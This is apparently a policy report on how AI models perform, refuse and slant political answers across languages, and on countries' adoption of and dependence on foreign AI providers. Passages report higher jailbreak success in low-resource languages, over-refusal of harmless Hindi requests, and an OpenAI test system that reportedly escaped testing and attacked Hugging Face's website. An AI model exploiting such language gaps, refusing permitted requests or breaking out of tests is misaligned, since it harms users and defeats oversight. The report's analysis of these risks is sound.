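The models in both studies are now old, and newer ones probably follow instructions better in every language. The studies still show that good exam results in a language do not guarantee equally good performance on other tasks. For Yoruba or Shona, where even the exam results are weak, a government would need to test a model on the actual task, for example by having nurses rate a health assistant's replies.

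### Unsafe answers

A model can also be less safe in one language than in another, since refusals learned in English may only partly carry over. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared the answers of ChatGPT and GPT-4 across languages. In that study, harmful content was about three times as likely in low-resource languages, such as Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, as in high-resource ones, even when users were not trying to get around the safeguards.

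Developers have since made their models much better at refusing harmful requests, at least in widely spoken languages. Anthropic tests its models with requests that break its rules in English, Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian and Hindi. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a harmful response to 1.4% of these requests in English and 3.0% in Korean, about twice the English rate. For Sonnet 4.6, the rates fell to 0.6% in English and 0.7% in Korean, and the rate in Hindi was 0.2%, the lowest of the seven.

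Users are also worse off when a model is too cautious. Sonnet 4.6 refused 0.94% of harmless requests on sensitive topics in Hindi and 0.21% in English. An older model, Claude Opus 4.5, refused 1.47% in Hindi, about seven times its English rate of 0.20%. These rates are low, but a Hindi speaker with an innocent question about medicines is more likely than an English speaker to be refused.

None of the seven languages is low-resource, so the near-equal rates can't be assumed to hold for Igbo or Somali. Anthropic also has a harder set of requests, in which the harmful purpose is less obvious, but it ran that set only in English. A model's grasp of a language should matter most for these requests, because the model must work out from the wording what the user wants. A regulator in Lagos or Mogadishu can therefore learn little from a developer's published safety results. Multilingual testing is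 now among the things governments ask for in international talks.

The older studies still give reason for concern about these languages, but they do not provide a current figure. Refusals have improved most where companies test them, and the exam scores show that models understand Igbo and Yoruba less well than Hindi. A model that misreads a harmful request may fail to refuse it, but it may also misread the request so badly that its answer is useless. This is one reason a higher rate of unsafe answers does not necessarily mean more harm.

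### Which languages have nearly caught up

In a rough comparison of the published averages, Sonnet 4.6 scored 9 points lower than in English across the 12 languages Anthropic groups as low-resource, and about 2.5 points lower across the other 29. The gaps were about 6 and 2 points for GPT-5.2 Pro, and about 5 and a little under 2 for Gemini 3 Pro. Most of the remaining language gap on exam questions is therefore in a minority of the languages tested.

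The major languages of Europe and East Asia have nearly caught up with English on exam questions. Japanese is the best-documented example, and Hindi has now nearly caught up too. The remaining differences are in longer tasks, knowledge of local matters and cost per answer. Bengali, Kannada and most other Indian languages in MILU are close behind, with Malayalam, Punjabi and Odia a few points further back. Nepali and Sinhala have similar results, even though Anthropic classes them as low-resource.

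Swahili and Amharic are 4 to 6 points behind English, depending on the model. Hausa, Somali, Shona and Malagasy are about 4 to 11 points behind. Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa have clearly not caught up. Yoruba has tens of millions of speakers, and developers have known about its poor scores for years because it is in every version of the test that OpenAI and Anthropic use.

The tests leave out most languages. Oromo, Zulu, Burmese and Khmer each have more than ten million speakers, but none is among the 42 languages of GMMLU or the ten Indian languages of MILU. Models may well score lower in these languages than in Igbo, since researchers tend to build tests first for languages that already have some text and tools.

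## Whether weaker language support lowers the use of AI

A Khmer speaker who gets poor answers from a chatbot may give up on it, use it less, or switch to English. Anyone who switches still counts as a user, so adoption figures show only part of a language gap's effect. The widest comparison of AI use between countries comes from Microsoft, which sells AI products and can estimate use from data that Windows computers send back.

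### How Microsoft counts users

Microsoft publishes an estimate of the share of people aged 15 to 64 in each country who use generative AI. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains the method. Microsoft uses the usage records of Windows users who have not opted out to count how many visit any of 19 AI services. It multiplies the result by an adjustment for how many people in the country have a computer or tablet, then adds an estimate for phones based on how much of the country's web traffic comes from them.

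If 40% of a country's Windows users use AI and the device adjustment is 0.25, the estimated share of the working-age population using AI on computers is 10%. If phones carry as much web traffic as computers, the method adds 10 percentage points for phone users and subtracts 1 for people who use AI on both, which gives 19%. If phones carry twice as much traffic, the estimate is 28%. In countries where most people go online by phone, much of the estimate is therefore inferred from the minority with computers.

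The measure has other weaknesses. It probably undercounts users in China, because its list of services includes the Chinese chatbots DeepSeek, ERNIE Bot and Tongyi Qianwen but not ByteDance's popular chatbot Doubao. Microsoft also has little telemetry from Russia and Iran. Where few users share their data, the researchers blend the country's figure with the world average. Only 111 of the 147 economies have their own estimate. The researchers give the others, including more than twenty in Africa, a regional average, so Nigeria, Ghana and Benin all had the same figure, 8.71%, in the first half of 2025.

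### The gap between North and South

Microsoft published its figures for the second quarter of 2026 in September. Reporting on them, the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026) describes the Global North as wealthy industrial countries, such as the United States, Japan and South Korea, and the Global South as most of Africa and Latin America and parts of Asia. The last two columns below are calculated from Microsoft's shares.

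| Period | Global North (%) | Global South (%) | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9 | 13.1 | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7 | 14.1 | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5 | 15.4 | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8 | 16.2 | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap in use has widened in percentage points every time, but the ratio has hardly changed, so use has grown at nearly the same rate in both groups.

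Internet access accounts for a good part of the gap in AI use between North and South. According to the figures Microsoft uses, about 90% of people in the North are online and 66% in the South. Dividing the first-quarter shares of AI users by these percentages implies that roughly 31% of people online in the North use AI and 23% in the South, which lowers the ratio from 1.8 to 1.3. This estimate is crude because the internet figures are older and cover more than the working-age population, but it leaves much less of the gap for language to explain. Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) estimated that nearly four billion people lacked the basics needed to use AI.

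### A regression on language

Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025), in *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, tried to separate the effect of language on AI use from the effects of wealth and infrastructure. They sorted languages into three groups, largely by how much text each has in a large web collection. English, Russian and Japanese were high-resource, Arabic, Hindi and Korean were mid-resource, and languages such as Chichewa and Guarani were low-resource. They then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to pick one dominant language per country from the CIA's *World Factbook*, and gave each country its language's label. Any country whose language was not listed as high- or mid-resource counted as low-resource by default.

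In 2025, 9.9% of working-age people in these countries used AI, compared with 21.3% elsewhere. Because these countries also tend to be poorer and less connected, the researchers controlled for income per person, access to electricity, internet access and the age structure of the population.

They did this in two stages. For every country they estimated *p*, the probability that a country with its income, infrastructure and age structure would be in the low-resource group. Each country outside the group then got a weight, which in this kind of analysis is *p*/(1 − *p*). A country with a *p* of 0.5 counts fully and one with a *p* of 0.1 counts about a ninth as much, so Norway barely affects the comparison. With these weights they fitted a model of the form

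ln(*u*/(1 − *u*)) = *a* + *bL* + controls

where *u* is the expected share of AI users and *L* is 1 for a low-resource-language country and 0 for any other. The logarithm keeps predicted shares between 0 and 100%. The effect of language is the difference between the predictions for these countries with *L* set to 1 and with *L* set to 0.

The model predicts that 12.1% of people in these countries would use AI if their languages were better resourced. The actual share was 10.0%, so the estimated penalty is 2.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.8. The paper's headline figure of about 20% is the penalty divided by actual use. However, "20% lower" would naturally mean 20% below expected use, and the penalty is 17% of expected use. The penalty is also only 18% of the raw gap of 11.4 points, with an interval from about 3% to a third.

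The estimated penalty is uncertain. It ranges from 1.7 to 2.3 points across four statistical methods, and two of the four confidence intervals just include zero. After weighting, the comparison group provides only as much information as 21 equally weighted countries.

Some of the labels are also hard to defend. Misra and colleagues label Kenya and Nigeria high-resource because of English, but label Ghana and Zambia low-resource, although English is their official language too. They also label Indonesia low-resource, although Indonesian is on their own list of mid-resource languages. Random mistakes of this kind usually make an effect look smaller than it is, and Misra and colleagues report that other country classifications gave similar or larger gaps.

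The regional averages cause another problem. Ghana, Niger and Burkina Faso are low-resource in this scheme and Nigeria, Benin and Mali are high-resource, but all six have the same value, 8.71%, in Microsoft's measure. The data therefore can't show any real difference between these neighbours, and the six values are not independent observations.

The controls also leave out schooling, prices, second languages and region. Most of the low-resource group is in Africa, Central and South-East Asia and the Pacific, so *b* may reflect other things those countries have in common. The regression includes no measure of how well AI works in any language. The estimated penalty was 1.2 points in 2024. A separate test found no significant change between the two years, but that period is too short to tell whether better AI models are closing the gap. The paper's conclusion that better training data is "the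 only solution" goes well beyond what the regression can support.

### People who are already online

Misra, Wang and colleagues found relatively high AI use among people with an internet connection in many poor countries. If poor language support put people off, use among this group should be low. For the 15 least connected economies with their own estimates, they divided the share of AI users by the share of people online. On average, 23% of connected people in these economies used AI, against 20% in the other countries, although the share of the whole population using AI was much lower (9% against 17%). They concluded that access, more than demand, holds these countries back.

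Their country tables allow a closer look. The figures are for the first half of 2025, and the labels come from the language regression.

| Country | AI users, all working-age people (%) | AI users, people online (%) | Language label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zambia | 12 | 34 | Low |
| Pakistan | 10 | 33 | Low |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 11 | 26 | Low |
| Kenya | 8 | 22 | High |
| Georgia | 17 | 21 | Mid |
| Cambodia | 5 | 8 | Low |
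| Armenia | 6 | 8 | Low |
| Russia | 8 | 8 | High |

English is an official language in Zambia and Pakistan, as French is in Côte d'Ivoire. The third of Zambians who are online are probably richer, more urban and better educated than the rest, and many of them can use a chatbot in English. High use among them is weak evidence of how many Zambians would use AI if everyone had a connection. Neither English nor French is an official language in Cambodia. Cambodia has a higher income per person than Pakistan and roughly twice the proportion of people online, about 60%, but only 8% of those online use AI.

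Armenia and Georgia are neighbours with almost the same income per person, but measured AI use is nearly three times as high in Georgia, whose language the researchers rate as better resourced. But measured use in Russia is as low as in Armenia, even though Russian is one of the best-served languages in the world. Sparse telemetry or the limited availability of American services may explain some of the low figures in and around Russia.

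Dividing by a small number also exaggerates the result. The same calculation implies that 55% of Burundi's internet users use AI, which is hard to believe. The researchers took an average share of AI users for East Africa and divided it by Burundi's low rate of internet access. They left such cases out of their 15, but even for Zambia and Pakistan the figure depends on a rough estimate of computer ownership.

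### Korea and Japan

Changes over time within one country are better evidence, because income and internet access change little in a year. The share of working-age people using AI rose from 25.9% in the first half of 2025 to 37.1% in the first quarter of 2026 in South Korea, and from 16.7% to 22.5% in Japan. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reported that these shares reached 40.6% and 24.7% in the second quarter (*微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%*, 2026). Over the whole period, use grew by 57% in South Korea and 48% in Japan, compared with about 25% in both the United States and the world.

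Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) credits the rise in AI use in Korea partly to models' improved Korean. On questions from the Korean university entrance exam, GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o 75 and GPT-5 100. The company makes the same argument for Japan, where models' exam scores in Japanese have caught up with those in English. The argument fits both countries well because nearly everyone is online and most people work in the national language.

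But Microsoft names two other causes of Korea's increase in AI use. The government set up a national AI strategy committee and put AI into schools and public services. In April 2025, ChatGPT images in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli went viral and brought in millions of first-time users. Microsoft dates the general release of GPT-4o, with its better Korean, to the same month, so the national figures cannot be used to separate the effect of the images from the effect of better Korean.

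Other countries where AI use grew quickly provide mixed evidence that better support for smaller languages helps. From the first half of 2025 to early 2026, use grew by about 25–32% in Mongolia, Laos and Cambodia, which fits that idea. But it also grew by about a quarter in Russia and El Salvador, whose languages models already handled well. Growth rates also tend to look high in countries that start from low use, such as Thailand, which was among the fastest growers but had still reached only 13.4% by the second quarter of 2026.

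Even with the better models, the share of people using AI in Japan is still 8 percentage points lower than in the United States and 16 points lower than in Korea. The United States ranks only 21st, although it has the best-served language and most of the leading developers. The United Arab Emirates, at 73.3%, has more than twice the American share, largely because of years of government policy.

### Switching to English

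Daepp and Slaughter (2026), in *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, sampled 686,722 conversations that 54,841 people in 227 countries and territories had with Microsoft's free Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. In Europe and the Americas, the share of users who mostly wrote in English was generally lower than the share of the population who know English, while in Asia and Africa it was higher.

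They then compared each language's use with the average score of 15 models on a translated exam. Languages scoring below about 65, even Arabic, had less than a hundredth as much use as English. Above that score, use rose with the score. The African languages tested averaged 41, and hardly anyone used them with AI.

This study is the most direct evidence that language support changes behaviour, but it does not prove causation. People who took up AI in 2024 were probably more educated than their neighbours and more likely to know English. The study also found that schoolwork was a main use in poorer countries. Secondary schools in much of Africa teach in English or French, so pupils there would have a reason to ask in those languages even if the AI's Swahili were good. The sample excludes anyone who had fewer than five conversations, so it misses people who tried Copilot in Hausa once or twice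 and gave up. Models have improved a great deal since, and the threshold of 65 may not apply to newer ones.

### Price and access

DeepSeek, the Chinese chatbot released in January 2025, became popular in places where American services had not. Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek's use in Africa is two to four times as high as in other regions. Microsoft attributes this to the chatbot being free and needing no credit card, the model's open weights, and promotion by Huawei and other Chinese firms through partnerships and telecom services. The company does not list better handling of African languages as a reason.

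OpenAI also had a free version of ChatGPT, so price cannot be the whole explanation. The promotion probably mattered a good deal. DeepSeek has large market shares in Russia, Cuba and Belarus, where restrictions limit American services. It has hardly any users in Israel and South Korea, where other chatbots already met people's needs. People seem willing to choose an easily available model over one that may be somewhat better, at least when both are good enough in a language they can use.

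### How much language explains

The best estimate is that language accounts for a little under a fifth of the difference in AI use between low-resource-language countries and the rest, though the share could be anywhere from close to nothing to a third. Wealth, electricity, internet access and age account for most of the difference. The true effect of language could be larger, because some country labels are doubtful and people who switch to English still count as users. It could also be smaller, because the estimate doesn't control for schooling or region.

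Weaker language support probably lowers AI use more in some countries than in others. The effect should be small in Zambia, where most people lack a connection and many of those who have one know English, and larger in Cambodia, where more people are online and fewer can fall back on another language. It may grow in countries like Zambia as connections spread, because the newcomers will be less likely to read English than the people already online. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists electricity, connectivity, data, skills and institutions as the constraints on adoption, and recommends small, cheap models adapted to local languages. Putting connectivity before language seems right, since people without a phone signal can't use a chatbot even if it speaks Bemba.

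### Why use matters to governance

A state has some influence over AI providers when many people there use their products, because a provider that leaves loses those customers. This influence depends more on the number of users and what they spend than on the share of the population using AI. Only 14% of India's nearly one billion working-age people used AI in the first half of 2025, but that is around 140 million users, more than twice as many as in the United States. In Zambia, 12% of a working-age population of perhaps 11 or 12 million is about 1.4 million users. Removing a language penalty of 2 percentage points would add some 240,000 more, too few to change how an American company treats Zambia's regulators.

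Use also produces data, such as conversations and ratings, that developers can use to find where a model fails. More of this data in Hausa would help improve a model's Hausa. But the data goes to the company that runs the service, so Nigerian firms benefit only if some of the services are Nigerian or the provider shares what it learns. Microsoft describes the United States and China as competing to promote their own models abroad, including to African users.

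The third benefit is expertise. A health ministry that runs an AI helpline in Bemba learns what the model gets wrong, which helps its staff write a testing requirement or challenge a company's claims. Without that experience, they would have to rely on the developer's published results, and the main multilingual exams do not include Bemba.

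## How a model's political answers change with the language

The language of a question can affect a model's political answers as well as its accuracy. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, asked three current models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google how much they agreed with twenty statements about the war in Ukraine, in 112 languages. Ten statements were pro-Russian, for example that NATO's expansion bears much of the responsibility for the war, and ten were pro-Ukrainian. The score is average agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones, on a scale from −100 to 100.

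The models leaned towards Ukraine in every language, but to different degrees. The score, where a more negative number means a stronger lean towards Ukraine, was −70 in Ukrainian, −54 in Swedish, −45 in Russian, −43 in Mandarin and −27 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. Chupilkin then matched languages to the countries where they are official. Where the models leaned less towards Ukraine, governments tended to have given it less aid (a correlation of −0.71 among 41 donors), the public tended to have a better opinion of Russia (0.57 across 35 countries) and diplomats tended to have supported Ukraine less often in the UN General Assembly (0.38 across 183). Those votes took place in 2022 and early 2023, so answers from 2026 models can't have influenced them. More likely, a country's politics shapes both its votes and the text its people write.

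Weak language support may also explain part of the range. A model that performs very poorly in Sango may give middling scores to every statement, which brings the result closer to zero and makes it look relatively pro-Russian.

### State media in the training text

A model answering in a given language draws most heavily on training text in that language. If a government wrote or approved most of the text about its leaders, the answers will tend to favour them, even if nobody at the AI company intended this. Waight, Yang and colleagues argue in *State media control influences large language models* (2026) that authoritarian governments are well placed to supply such text. State media are usually free to read, while many independent newspapers charge for access and some are suing AI companies over the use of their articles. State outlets also repeat the same phrases, which makes them easier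 for a model to learn, and censors remove competing accounts.

Their main case is China. They collected about 530,000 newspaper articles that they could trace to government scripts, and 199,000 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of Xi Jinping. They looked for the same word sequences in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training collection derived from Common Crawl. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, overlapped heavily with the state material, 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of this text.

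The training data of commercial models are secret, so the researchers tested five of these models indirectly, giving them the first half of 20-word phrases typical of state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the Chinese web. The models had probably seen the state media phrases in training.

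To test whether such text changes answers, the researchers continued pretraining Llama 2, a small open-weight model whose training data included very little Chinese. After training on 6,400 government-scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer about China than the original model to almost 80% of questions in Chinese. Other state-controlled news and general Chinese web text had a similar but weaker effect. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China is a democratic country.

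The experiment probably overstates the effect in commercial models. Llama 2's training data included little other Chinese text to balance the articles, and the articles came last, when training text tends to have the most influence. But the difference between the effects of scripted articles and ordinary Chinese text is good evidence that the government's contribution has an influence separate from that of the language.

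Commercial models show the pattern the experiment predicts. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China 75% of the time, compared with 53% for questions about other subjects. When a language model judged the answers, the figures were 84% for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus, higher than for the same companies' smaller models. Results were similar for questions that real users had asked about Xi or the Communist Party.

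Waight and colleagues then looked beyond China, at 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their official language. They compared models' answers about each government in that language with their answers in English. The less free a country's press, the more the local-language answers favoured its government. The trend did not appear when they asked about the United States or China instead, so it does not simply reflect models giving blander answers in some languages.

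They ran these audits between 2023 and early 2025, but the pattern has lasted. Messing, a co-author, repeated the main studies on current models and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers across 38 countries. The newer models also completed far more of the state media phrases from memory.

### The developer's choices

A company also shapes a model's political answers when it trains the model further after pretraining. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven open-weight models before and after this stage. They described invented incidents between pairs of countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and asked which side had acted more justifiably. They also swapped the countries' roles, so that a preference for whichever side defended itself would not be counted as a preference for China. They measured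 preference for China in log-odds, where 0 is neutral, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour, and +3 means about 20 to 1.

Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15, close to neutral, before refinement and +2.91 afterwards. All three Western models moved against China, and three of the four Chinese ones moved towards it, though only Qwen ended up clearly on China's side. With only seven companies, this split could be due to chance (p = 0.125). The models were also small, and it is unclear whether the companies intended the shifts or caused them while training for something else.

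Bladon and Bent conclude that geopolitical bias comes from refinement and not from the training text, but their figures suggest the text may also contribute. Even before refinement, all seven models were slightly more favourable to China in Chinese than in English, by 0.06 to 0.81, though some of that difference could come from the translations, which imitated the style of Xinhua, China's state news agency. Their scenarios also left out Taiwan, Tiananmen and Xinjiang, and did not ask about Chinese leaders, the subjects on which Waight and colleagues found the most state text. Refinement may determine which country a model favours in an imaginary border clash, while the training text shapes how it describes Xi Jinping.

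Developers can also change how a model responds after its release. Waight and colleagues point to xAI, which acknowledged that a change to its chatbot Grok had steered it towards a particular political topic.

### The law where the developer works

Article 4 of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in an English version from the law firm Sidley, requires services to adhere to "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion of state power. The rules exempt services that companies do not offer to the public in China, but if a company sells the same model in China and abroad, the model is likely to have the same limits abroad.

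A national safety standard for generative AI, with more detailed requirements, took effect in November 2025, according to *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET considers it unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts, given the fierce competition among Chinese developers. A draft standard for training data, also translated by CSET, lists violations of socialist core values first among its risks. Under such a standard, the law would cover a model's training text as well as its answers.

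Limits of this kind should appear in every language, whereas the influence of local media should vary by language. DeepSeek's models fit the first pattern. Waight and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 gave more pro-China answers than GPT-4o to 99% of their questions, in English as well as in Chinese. Outsiders cannot tell how much of this DeepSeek chose and how much the law required, because a Chinese company has reason to go further than the rules require.

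### Seventeen models on Taiwan

A test of models on Taiwan's status shows how hard it is to separate these influences. Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, put ten questions to 17 models in Traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan, and in English. They included "Is Taiwan a country?" and "Who governs Taiwan?". Some of the scores out of ten were:

| Model | Developer's country | Chinese | English |
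|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | United States | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-4o Mini | United States | 10 | 10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | United States | 10 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | United States | 8 | 10 |
| MiniMax M2 | China | 5 | 6 |
| DeepSeek Chat | China | 5 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | China | 3 | 2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | China | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | China | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3 Max | China | 0 | 0 |

Ko reports language bias in 15 of the 17 models, all except the two with perfect scores. But in the paper's table, scores differ between languages for only 12 models, seven of which did better in English and five in Chinese.

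Ko also writes that Chinese models do worse in English and suggests that their makers tuned them to spread Beijing's position abroad, but calls this explanation speculative. Only three of the six Chinese models did worse, two of them by a single question, and only DeepSeek Chat's gap was significant (p = 0.046). An exact version of the same test, which suits such small numbers better, gives p = 0.125. A simpler possible explanation is that questions in Traditional Chinese lead a model to draw on text from Taiwan and Hong Kong.

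The scoring also assumes that one political position is correct. To pass, a response had to acknowledge the sovereignty and self-government of the Republic of China (Taiwan), and it failed automatically if it contained phrases such as "One China principle". A model could therefore fail even if it explained Beijing's position accurately and attributed it to Beijing. Ko is a member of Taiwan's legislature, and a benchmark from a legislator in Beijing would presumably reverse many of the scores. The test can show a Taiwanese ministry which models contradict its government, but it does not measure neutrality.

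Qwen3 Max answered some questions with Beijing's position and returned an error message for others, which suggests a filter on the company's servers. A government that ran a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines would avoid such a filter, but not the positions the model learned in training.

### A crisis game in English and Turkish

Single questions may not show how a model behaves in a long dispute. Mehmetcik (2026), in *The Shibboleth Effect*, had six models act out a maritime crisis based on the conflict between Greece and Turkey. Each model played a state or an international body and issued public statements over five rounds. The study ran ten games in English and ten in Turkish. GPT-4o rated the 586 usable statements from 0 to 1 for concessions and for coercive language, such as threats and ultimatums.

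Three of the 12 comparisons between the languages remained significant after correction for the number of tests, all of them for coercive language. Llama 4 became more threatening in Turkish, from 0.65 to 0.77. Gemini 3.1 Pro became much less threatening, from 0.48 to 0.19, and DeepSeek-R1 slightly less, from 0.87 to 0.76. GPT-4o showed no clear change, but ten games per language are enough to detect only large effects.

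These results can't show why a particular model changed. Llama 4 always played the state modelled on Greece, so its harsher tone may come from the way Turkish texts describe Greece. The players also responded to one another, so Gemini may have been reacting to different behaviour by the others. No person checked whether GPT-4o rated Turkish and English by the same standard. Still, the three changes went in different directions, so a foreign ministry could not correct for the language with one general rule. It would have to test its chosen model in the intended language and role.

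### How much the differences matter

Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, give the best sense of scale. They had 11 models write roughly 74,000 passages on 14 political topics in 16 languages, some in favour of a policy, some against it and some neutral. They then measured where each model's neutral passages fell between its own passages for and against. This avoids the weakness of Ko's test, which requires deciding in advance what a neutral text looks like.

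Language and its interaction with the topic accounted for 62% of the systematic variation in answers, and everything to do with the choice of model for only 12%. Switching from an American to a Chinese model therefore changed the answers less, on average, than switching from English to Thai. However, systematic variation was just 12% of the total. The rest came mostly from the wording of the request, so two phrasings in one language could differ more than two languages did. No language leaned the same way on every topic, and the differences between languages matched measures of national culture no better than chance. All the models received the same translations, which may have caused some of these differences. Answers in a language seem to follow national politics most closely on questions about a particular government or war, and much less on subjects such as renewable energy.

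Users can miss even a moderate difference between a model's answers in two languages. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that users can't compare their answers with those given in languages they don't read. A French newspaper and a Vietnamese one are visibly different sources, but a chatbot has the same name in both countries.

The evidence is weakest on whether the slant affects opinion. Chupilkin cites a survey in which 10% of respondents had used a chatbot for news in the previous week, and experiments in which GPT-4 persuaded people in online debates. None of these studies tested whether answers in different languages change public opinion or policy. Waight and colleagues examined how people use ChatGPT for Chinese politics. In their sample of political requests in Chinese, half were for text such as a school essay or a work document,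 and 30% were for information or opinions. The slant may therefore spread more through the documents users hand in or publish than by persuading the users themselves.

### Influence without a model

A government can affect the answers of American models that it neither owns nor regulates. Waight and colleagues expect this influence to be strongest when an institution publishes a great deal, uses consistent phrases, and writes in a language that has little other training text and few speakers abroad. Vietnam's government is therefore more likely to influence models than Cuba's, whose Spanish-language press competes with that of some twenty other countries. Democracies can also influence models this way. The researchers found signs that official vaccination schedules shape what models answer in different languages, so a health ministry that publishes clear, freely available text can improve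 the advice its citizens get from a foreign chatbot.

This influence is mostly over a country's own language community, though some of it extends to other languages. In the Llama 2 experiment, Chinese state articles also changed answers in Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean, which share some characters or word pieces with Chinese. But shaping what its own citizens read does not give a state a say in the rules that other states write for AI. The influence is also easy to lose, since a company could translate every question into English before answering it, or retrain the model. Waight and colleagues think governments have so far gained it largely by accident.

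The evidence is thinnest for poorly served languages. The 37-country study left out languages that commercial models could not write well enough, but *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) extends tests of political ideology to more than 30 languages, including Sindhi, Pashto, Balochi and Zulu. A Sango speaker who asks about a war probably gets a view formed mainly from English or French text. The scarcity of text also makes models' answers in such languages easier to influence. A few thousand articles were enough to shift the answers of a small model trained on little Chinese text, and a foreign broadcaster with a free archive in Hausa could supply that many as easily as the Nigerian government.

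## How countries come to depend on foreign AI providers

A ministry that answers citizens' questions with a foreign chatbot usually depends on several companies. One designs the chips, another owns the data centre and a third may have developed the model. Any of them can stop supplying its part, and replacing that part may take anywhere from a few days to more than a decade.

### Chips, cloud, models, services, filters and tests

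Chips are the hardest layer to replace. The United Nations panel names three companies that each hold at least 80% of a world market: ASML in Europe makes the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the most advanced chips, and Nvidia in the United States designs AI chips. Governments can block sales of new chips. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) reports that US export controls delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer. A ban takes effect slowly because the chips a country already has keep working. But few countries, if any, could replace the whole supply chain within a decade, and even switching from Nvidia to its American rivals AMD or Intel requires rewriting a lot of code.

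Cloud companies own the data centres where most ministries and firms run their software, and the three largest have over 60% of the market. A cloud company can close an account within hours, which cuts the customer off from its data and from every program that runs there. The CLOUD Act of 2018 also lets American authorities compel US companies to hand over data they store abroad, and the London think tank Chatham House reports growing concern about this even among American allies. A customer with backups and standard software could probably move to another provider within months, but one that relied on its provider's own databases and tools would need longer.

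The developer of a closed model can withdraw it, restrict who may use it or replace it with a version that behaves differently. Switching to another company's model is technically easy, because software that calls one company's API can call another's after small changes and a round of testing, but the other companies may be subject to the same government.

Officials mostly use models through services, such as chatbots or helplines, that also hold their accounts, documents and settings. By June 2026, Meinhardt and colleagues had found 18 projects under OpenAI for Countries, a programme that adapts OpenAI's models to local languages and public services. The customers cannot inspect or modify the underlying models. Iceland exchanged data for access in a partnership with OpenAI to preserve Icelandic. If OpenAI ended such a partnership, the country could keep a copy of its data but would lose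 the adapted model, and adapting another could take months.

Providers also run safety filters that block some requests and answers, and they can tighten these without notice. In July 2026, a system that OpenAI was testing with lowered safeguards broke out of the test and attacked Hugging Face's website. Kendra Schaefer, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, said on the Trivium China Podcast that Hugging Face tried to investigate with American commercial models, but their filters could not tell an attacker from a company defending itself. She said Hugging Face instead used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu.

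Hugging Face could replace the filtered models quickly because it has expert staff and was probably working in English. A government that wanted its own filter in Somali would first have to collect examples of Somali threats and scams. The United Nations panel gives the example of an East African scam that uses mobile money and local languages, and that existing safeguards may not fit.

Testing is the form of dependence that countries most often overlook. Developers design most safety tests, and governments mainly see the results developers choose to share, so a company can withhold evidence about a model it continues to sell. Most countries lack the experts to assess frontier models in general, but testing them in their own languages should be much easier. Nigeria, for example, has plenty of nurses, teachers and lawyers who speak Yoruba, and they could probably write a few thousand questions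 with agreed answers in months.

### What a country loses in its own language

When a foreign provider withdraws a model, the harm to a country depends on what it can still use. The loss in quality is the difference in performance, in the country's own language, between the withdrawn model and the best one the country can keep running.

How much quality users lose by switching AI models depends heavily on the replacement. In early 2026, switching from Gemini 3 Pro to GPT-5.2 Pro would have lowered exam scores in Igbo by only 2.8 points, while switching to Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have lowered them by about four times as much. All three models are American, so a single order from Washington could cut off access to all of them. The scores do not cover the open-weight models that a country could run itself, so they don't measure how far quality would fall after such an order.

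Suppose a ministry puts *N* questions a year to a foreign model, which answers a share *q* correctly. The best model the ministry could run itself answers a share *f* correctly. If the foreign provider leaves and the ministry switches to that model, it gets *N* × (*q* − *f*) more wrong answers a year.

| Illustration | Well-served language | Poorly served language |
|---|---|---|
| Questions a year (*N*) | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
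| Correct with the foreign model (*q*) | 94% | 80% |
| Correct with the model it can keep (*f*) | 90% | 60% |
| Fall in quality | 4 points | 20 points |
| Extra wrong answers a year | 40,000 | 20,000 |

The fall in quality is five times as large in the poorly served language, but the total harm is half as large because the ministry uses the model much less. Poor service can therefore lower dependence. A health ministry that never trusted a chatbot in Chichewa still has its clerks and its telephone line, and would lose little if the provider left.

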